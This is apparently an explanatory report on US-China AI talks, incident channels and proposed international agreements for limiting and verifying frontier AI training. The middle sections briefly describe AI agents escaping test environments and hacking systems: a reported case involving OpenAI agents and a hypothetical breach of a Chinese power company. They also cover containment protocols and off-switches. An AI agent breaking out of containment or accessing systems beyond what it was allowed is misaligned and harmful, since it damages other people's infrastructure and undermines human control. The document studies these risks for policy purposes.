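Both powers can take part in two United Nations bodies, which the General Assembly defined in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together and held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither body can bind a state, and Magliveras sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. Their advantage over WAICO and Pax Silica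 is that neither rival leads them. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's first members, so being able to take part does not guarantee that both powers will use the results.

The direct talks began before either body existed. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

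Neither side can verify from outside that the other is keeping this promise, since a human and a computer can send the same launch order. The promise may hold anyway, because few leaders would want to hand the decision to launch to a machine, whatever the rival did. In Stein's terms, it is close to self-enforcing, which also means it changed little.

Xi met President Donald Trump three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that they signed nothing. In late September, in Washington, they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called that month's exchange the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but they had already held one in Geneva in 2024. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three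 days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. Neither government cancelled the meeting, which suggests that both were willing to discuss accidents despite their dispute over hardware.

### Two accounts of the same meetings

For the September summit, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry and compares its wording with the White House's. The American and Chinese sources for Shenzhen are less evenly matched. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* pairs Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks to CNBC with a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. China also published an official summary, but the White House had not yet released one when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

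| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks (September)** | "China-US AI Dialogue" | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
| **Their purpose (September)** | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | Much the same |
| **Incidents (September)** | A "bilateral communication channel" | Much the same |
| **Human control (November)** | Xi said the two countries should keep AI "under human control" | The leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" |
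| **Chips (November)** | Not in the official summary | Bessent said that sales of advanced chips to China would stay restricted |

The names differ partly because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to use his term. The Chinese ministry continued to write "AI". The difference matters because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official from either country could later argue that a super intelligence agreement doesn't cover an accident with an ordinary model.

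The difference over military decisions is more serious. Bessent described an agreement between the two leaders, whereas Xinhua reported a remark by Xi to Trump about AI in general. The accounts do not contradict each other, but only the United States has described a military commitment, and it did so through its Treasury secretary in a television interview.

Bessent's wording also leaves room for a good deal of automation. If an officer approves a list of 50 targets in the morning and an AI system decides in the afternoon which to strike and when, the officer's part in the decision may satisfy the first half of the formula. Whether the system has acted alone in a "major" action depends on what "major" means, which nobody has defined. Armed forces have a strong reason to read the word narrowly, because a drone that waits for permission may lose to one that does not. The Lima promise concerned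 a decision that leaders wanted to keep for themselves, but with ordinary weapons each side gains by automating while the other holds back, as in the restraint game.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating advanced models before release. This was one side's forecast, and such an exchange would not oblige either country to test a model, delay it or show anyone the results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump is freer to approve such discussions because he believes the United States is ahead, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

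The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The leaders expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

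### What the incident channel leaves open

The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that an AI incident could be a stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent or a market crash, and asked who would be at each end of the line. The September statements did not specify what counts as an incident, who would staff the line or what a caller would have to disclose.

The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war, and of unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems if these could create the same risk. Because the agreement listed these events, Soviet officers did not need to judge whether an event was generally alarming.

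A well-defined channel can still fail if one side refuses to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary, saying that the atmosphere was wrong. Political offices are most likely to refuse calls when relations are bad, which is when the calls matter most. A second channel between technical agencies might be more likely to stay open during a dispute, because staff could confirm an address or a time without seeming to make a concession.

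### What rivals can tell each other

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines three dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give the partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper concludes that research on verifying agreements and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

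A protocol for containing an agent during training does fairly well by these measures. Developers following it might cut the test computer off from the internet, log every attempt to connect and keep a switch that a human can reach. A rival that copies the protocol gets agents that escape less often. The United States made a similar calculation in 1962, when a defence official publicly described the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would fit its own. The idea was useful without the circuit diagram, and adding locks would not make Soviet weapons more powerful.

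Tests are harder to share, though two governments can safely agree on how to record the settings and the number of attempts. The questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge show which steps an expert considers difficult, and a developer could train a model to answer those questions. Sharing scores would reveal how far ahead one side is. Bessent's "best practices" could mean recording methods, questions or scores.

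The main objection to sharing safety work with a rival is that it can also improve capability. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, which later made chatbots useful enough to sell. A developer that trusts its agents not to escape can also run more of them with fewer staff, so sharing a containment protocol probably helps a rival commercially to some extent. Sharing it is still worthwhile if one country's escaped agent can damage the other's power grid.

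### One incident, from detection to notification

OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how either country would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

| Hours after detection | In China | In the United States |
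|---|---|---|
| **0** | A power company finds an intruder on a server that schedules repairs | Nobody has noticed anything |
| **4** | Engineers trace the traffic to rented American computers and tell the government | An AI developer finds that an agent has left its test environment |
| **8** | Officials discuss whether this is the start of an attack | The developer stops the agent and reads its logs |
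| **14** | The government prepares a response | The developer finds the Chinese address and calls Washington |
| **18** | Someone has to answer | Officials decide that this is an incident and use the channel |

The gap between hours 8 and 14 depends on a private company, which may hope to fix the problem quietly. A channel between governments can't work faster than companies report to them. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify.

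At hour 18 the Americans have to choose what to disclose. They lose little by sharing the time of the break-in, the systems the agent touched and the addresses it used, and these details help the power company remove it. They do not need to name the model or describe how they trained it. The harder decision is whether to reveal the software flaw that let the agent in. Concealing it leaves the power company exposed, but if they reveal it before the manufacturer has fixed it, Chinese hackers could use it against American companies with the same software.

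The Chinese officials then have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident. Suppose they first think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect the Americans to call nine times in ten after an accident, and six times in ten after an attack, to disguise it. A call then raises their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent.

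If the message lists every address the agent used, China can shut the agent out completely. That would ruin a real attack, so a real attacker would send such a list perhaps one time in ten, and the chance of an accident rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent.

Once a channel exists, silence is also evidence. With the first set of figures, if no call comes, the chance that the event was an accident falls from 50 per cent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent. A government that sets up a channel and then stays silent while its lawyers decide whether an event counts as an incident may therefore look guiltier than if it had no channel.

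## Proposed AI agreements that begin with some states

No arrangement that governments had built by late 2026 limits how far a developer may train an AI model, but researchers have drafted several that would. In each of the three designs below, a group of states starts alone and uses access to markets or advanced chips to draw in the rest. The designs differ most in the role they give China, which is a founding member in the strictest one.

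### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Similar bodies already check how countries regulate aircraft, ships and banks. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, judges a country on 11 outcomes as well as on its laws, and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The AI body would likewise check whether a country has adopted the international standards and whether its regulators can enforce them.

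A group of like-minded states would set up the organisation. Under one possible standard, each member would license frontier models that take more than about 10²⁴ operations to train, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer.

Members would refuse AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified country, and they could refuse to send chips to that country. For example, they would refuse a phone that contains a translation model from an uncertified country, even if its maker assembled it in a certified country. The maker would therefore have a reason to switch models.

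The organisation could also require every member to write these trade restrictions into its own law. A member that kept trading with uncertified countries could then lose its own certificate. Punishment would therefore be the default, and states would have to coordinate to prevent it rather than, as is usual, to impose it. Trager and colleagues warn that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

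A country would join by passing the assessment. If it could not afford a regulator of its own, the organisation could monitor its companies for it. Outside help has a precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train staff after a 2016 audit of the country. If a certified country stopped complying, the organisation would withdraw the certificate and the other members would apply their trade rules, without a vote in the UN Security Council.

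The design covers only civilian AI, which leaves a large gap. A government could keep its certificate while its army trained a more powerful model that no outsider examined. Trager and colleagues think that military limits would take longer to agree on, and that civilian rules could serve as practice for them.

### An agency and a chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines four institutions, two of which borrow from nuclear law. The paper appeared online in July 2025.

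| Institution | What it would do |
|---|---|
| **National regulation** | Make developers report large training runs, protect their models from theft and accept independent tests before release |
| **International AI Agency** | Check national regulation, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear sites, and help to share the benefits of AI |
| **Secure Chips Agreement** | Let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency has certified their regulation |
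| **Allied project** | Bring the United States, its allies and private companies together to train frontier models at well-guarded sites |

The chip agreement would turn today's export licences into a reward for good regulation. Suppliers would first give each chip an identity number and record it in a registry. Later they would add custody records, random audits and security features on the chips.

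Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear export list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A few governments could therefore cut off most of the supply. But the plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing more computing power. Belfield accepts that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms or training across scattered sites ended that trend.

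Belfield expected the work to take years or decades, and some of the measures it would build on have since weakened. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US order that required developers to report large training runs. The proposed agency was meant to grow out of the network of government evaluators, which has so far produced guidance and joint tests but has not carried out inspections.

### A treaty that starts with the two rivals

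In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would start with the United States and China. The institute, an American research group, expects AI far smarter than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The treaty would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

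| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Training with more than 10²⁴ operations** | Banned |
| **Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations** | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| **Training with less than 10²² operations** | Free |
| **Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations** | Banned |
| **Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s** | Only in declared, monitored buildings |
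| **Research on more efficient training or better AI chips** | Banned or supervised |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical AI or self-driving cars. Companies could also keep running the models they already have, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

Other states could sign, but the United States and China would form the treaty's governing council and decide whom to add to it. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If an outsider or a member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues say that stating this openly would make the threat more effective and help prevent its misuse. But the threat would be either unconvincing or extremely dangerous against a nuclear-armed state such as Russia.

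A more basic problem with the rules on breaches is that the council needs consensus to order an inspection of a suspected site or to find a violation. If Washington suspected a secret Chinese data centre, Beijing could veto the inspection, and Washington could likewise veto one in the United States. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence, routine monitoring of declared sites and the threat of acting alone.

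Taiwan poses another difficulty because it makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, but Beijing would not accept it as an equal signatory. The draft's solution is based on a nuclear precedent in which Taiwan accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They outline steps toward it, starting with joint declarations, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The planned US–China incident channel resembles one of these early steps.

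| | Certification | Four institutions | US–China treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts** | Like-minded states | States that regulate frontier AI, with the United States and its allies running the joint project | The United States and China |
| **What members owe** | Licensing at home and limits on trade with outsiders | Regulation that the agency can check | A halt to large training runs, declared chips and limits on research |
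| **What outsiders lose** | Sales of AI products to members, and perhaps chips | The most advanced chips | Chips and chipmaking machines, with a risk of sanctions or force |
| **How they join** | Pass an assessment | Get the agency's certificate | Sign and accept monitoring |
| **Who decides on breaches** | The organisation, whose members then restrict trade | The agency, whose findings determine access to chips | The United States and China by consensus, though any member may act alone in an emergency |

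### What a training limit counts

A training limit caps the total number of calculations that go into one model:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed in use × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If a developer uses 10,000 of them at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

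10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

The designs would treat this run differently. It falls below 10²⁶, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. It would need a licence under Trager and colleagues' example threshold. The treaty would ban it, since it is about 31 times the treaty's limit, which the developer would pass in less than three days.

A state needs few hidden chips to exceed a low limit. At the same speed, about 320 chips can reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. If a state declares 10,000 chips and conceals another 1,000, it can secretly train a model at three times the limit. It could also divide 320 chips into 20 groups of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring, and train one model across all of them. The treaty therefore also bans research on this kind of distributed training.

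Better algorithms weaken the limit without anyone cheating. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that each year developers needed only about a third as many operations as the year before for the same performance. At that rate, after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that had once taken 2.7 × 10²⁵, almost as many as the 10,000-chip run. To keep the treaty equally strict, the technical body would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. The largest unmonitored group would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three, when inspectors would have to watch individual computers.

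A single invention can suddenly have the same effect. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

Belfield would instead raise the threshold over time, so that it applied only to the few largest models. That would keep the burden on companies low, but increasingly capable models would escape scrutiny as algorithms improved.

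### Finding the chips

As the first step in verification, the draft treaty gives each member 120 days to declare every group of chips above the limit, with its location and serial numbers. Each member then updates its list every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

Inspectors compare the list with sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Suppose the records show that a country received 50,000 chips, but it declares 46,000 and has certificates for the destruction of 1,500. The other 2,500 may be in groups small enough to be legal, or someone may have smuggled them abroad. Used together for 90 days, they could perform nearly eight times as much computation as the treaty allows.

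Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much land and electricity. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The hidden cluster of 320 chips falls in the uncertain range. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can follow them from the few factories that make them.

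### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors then must distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer questions. With the methods used in 2025, chips exchange far more data during training, so slow cables between them can allow inference while making large-scale training impractical. Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic provide further clues.

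In a more direct check, an operator declares each job and keeps its code, data and saved copies of the model. Inspectors pick segments of the job, rerun them on a computer they trust and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the declared segments are false, 60 random checks will find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent are false, 60 checks will find one about 45 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need nearly 300 to reach 95 per cent.

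These checks cannot detect chips that an operator never declared, so they depend on a complete original count. They also become less useful if finished models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues think detecting forbidden research by an existing model would be much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

### Matching a test to a model

A developer could defeat a safety test by giving evaluators a cautious model and releasing a different one. To prevent this, the draft treaty has the technical body's own officials test a copy of the finished model at monitored sites.

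A hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, can show that two copies of a model are identical, because changing a single number in the model changes the code. The evaluator records the hash of the model it tests, and an inspector later calculates the hash of the model the company is running and checks that the two match. Nobody can reconstruct the model from its hash, so the company can publish the hash safely.

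This method has two weaknesses. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even when the model's behaviour hardly changes. A matching file also does not prove that the computer used that file during the test. To confirm that, evaluators need control of the computer or a chip that can reliably report what it has loaded.

### Asking the people who would know

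Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to follow the careers of many of them. Under their proposed agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Contracts that forbid employees to report violations would be void.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people work on the project. If each of 200 people has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. With ten people, it is under 10 per cent. Staff at a military laboratory would be less likely than this to speak, particularly because the draft lets a researcher's own government supervise the interview.

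### Chips that enforce the rules

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are proposed features of chips that would make verification easier or prevent some uses. For example, a chip could reply to a message from a trusted server to show roughly where it is. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip could also stop working unless both the US and Chinese governments regularly renewed its licence.

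Such features would reduce the need for resident inspectors, but each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden a way around them. A remote off-switch would also be a tempting target for hackers. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass the security of current chips, so they would begin with on-site inspectors.

| Method | State of development | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
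| **Sales records, satellite images and power data** | In use for other purposes | Days or weeks to find the largest sites |
| **Resident inspectors, seals and cameras** | The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, but no treaty puts them in AI data centres | 120 days to declare and gather chips, under the draft |
| **Rerunning declared jobs** | Research | No settled estimate |
| **Hashes of models** | In ordinary use for checking files | Available now |
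| **Secure reporting by chips** | Early versions | Months for weaker ones, two to five years for ones that could resist a government |
| **Putting secure features into widespread use** | Proposal | About four more years with new chips, or one to two if engineers can modify old ones |

The estimates for chip features come from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Scher and colleagues adopt most of them but give their own, more optimistic estimate of one to two years for modifying old chips.

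The costs are less certain than the timetable. Belfield expects compliance with national regulation to cost a small fraction of what companies spend on developing frontier models. The treaty could cost much more, because operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 chips cost about $310 million. If the chips last five years, each year they stay off while inspectors wait for a reliable way to verify them wastes about $60 million of that.

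### What inspectors could learn

Inspection may reveal the secrets that give one country a lead over another. An inspector who reads a company's code could take a better training method back to their own country, spreading the capability the agreement is meant to control.

Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by leaving inspections of advanced companies to their own governments. The international body would judge the regulators, so it would see much less of the technology. It could also learn how many operations a model needed and how well it scored, which shows how efficient the algorithms are without revealing how they work. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would still withhold some information that would improve the standards.

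Their solution works best among states that trust one another's regulators. The draft treaty assumes that the United States and China lack this trust, so its technical body would see the code and data for every monitored run. Inspectors could not carry data away, but the body would have to pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing. A French or Indian company would risk exposing its work to its two largest competitors.

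### A bloc that looks like containment

China could reasonably see an American-led chip agreement as another way to hold it back. Belfield calls the allied project non-adversarial but leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase, after the allies have combined their efforts. By then China would have had years to build a rival project.

Supporters can reply that certification would give China a way to join, which Pax Silica does not. But Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary for buying chips and probably not sufficient. China could meet every safety standard and still be refused chips on military grounds. For certification to work like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, the chip-exporting states would have to commit in advance to what a certified rival could buy.

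### Signing and defecting

A state might sign to obtain chips, then leave once it had enough. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The draft AI treaty requires a year's notice, during which a departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. A state that wanted to race would have little reason to comply, so the draft also makes it harder to prepare to leave. The council has to approve each transfer of chipmaking machines, because they can supply a country with chips for many years. Sales of chips to members are normally allowed, since chips soon become outdated.

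The other members would have time to respond to a breach if they noticed it early, even though the dispute procedure gives an accused state five days to explain itself. A data centre with 10,000 chips can pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three days, but that would not by itself create a dangerous model with the algorithms of 2025, since dozens of existing models were trained with more computation. A run 100 times the limit would take most of a year on those chips, or about a month on 100,000. Better algorithms would shorten the time available to respond.

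### Rules that favour the leaders

Limits can also preserve the advantage of whoever is ahead when the limits take effect. Under the treaty, American and Chinese companies could keep running models that no newcomer would be allowed to build, and their governments could veto everyone else's medium-sized training runs. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar division by requiring inspections only of states without nuclear weapons.

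Scher and colleagues answer that an agreement needs the consent of the two strongest powers and that its terms must reflect this. They add that the United States would give up its technological lead, while members could keep using chips and existing AI. Anyone can already download some of the models above the limit. These benefits may persuade a small state with no prospect of training a frontier model, but they offer less to France, India or South Korea, whose developers could lose the chance to catch up.

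Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for whichever states are most advanced in AI at the time, and giving other states a voice too. This would let a rising country gain influence, whereas the treaty lets only the existing members expand its council.

### Could middle powers start one?

Countries that dislike rules written in Washington and Beijing could begin with their own rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares how such countries and the European Union regulate AI models that can do many tasks. Almost all address the same four functions in similar terms, but their rules differ in nearly everything else.

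Of the 17 jurisdictions that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model with a numerical threshold. The same model could therefore be covered in South Korea but not in Singapore. About a quarter of the laws and other measures cover a single sector, such as finance.

Certification would still be possible despite these differences, because it lets each country meet a common standard through its own laws. But members would need a shared definition before customs officers could decide which products to refuse. The EU and South Korea could start with a common threshold and invite others to adopt it.

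Middle powers have some leverage over the two leaders. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes lithography machines, South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, and the EU is a large market for AI services. But if they refused to certify the United States, the US government could withhold the American chips that most of their AI industries depend on.
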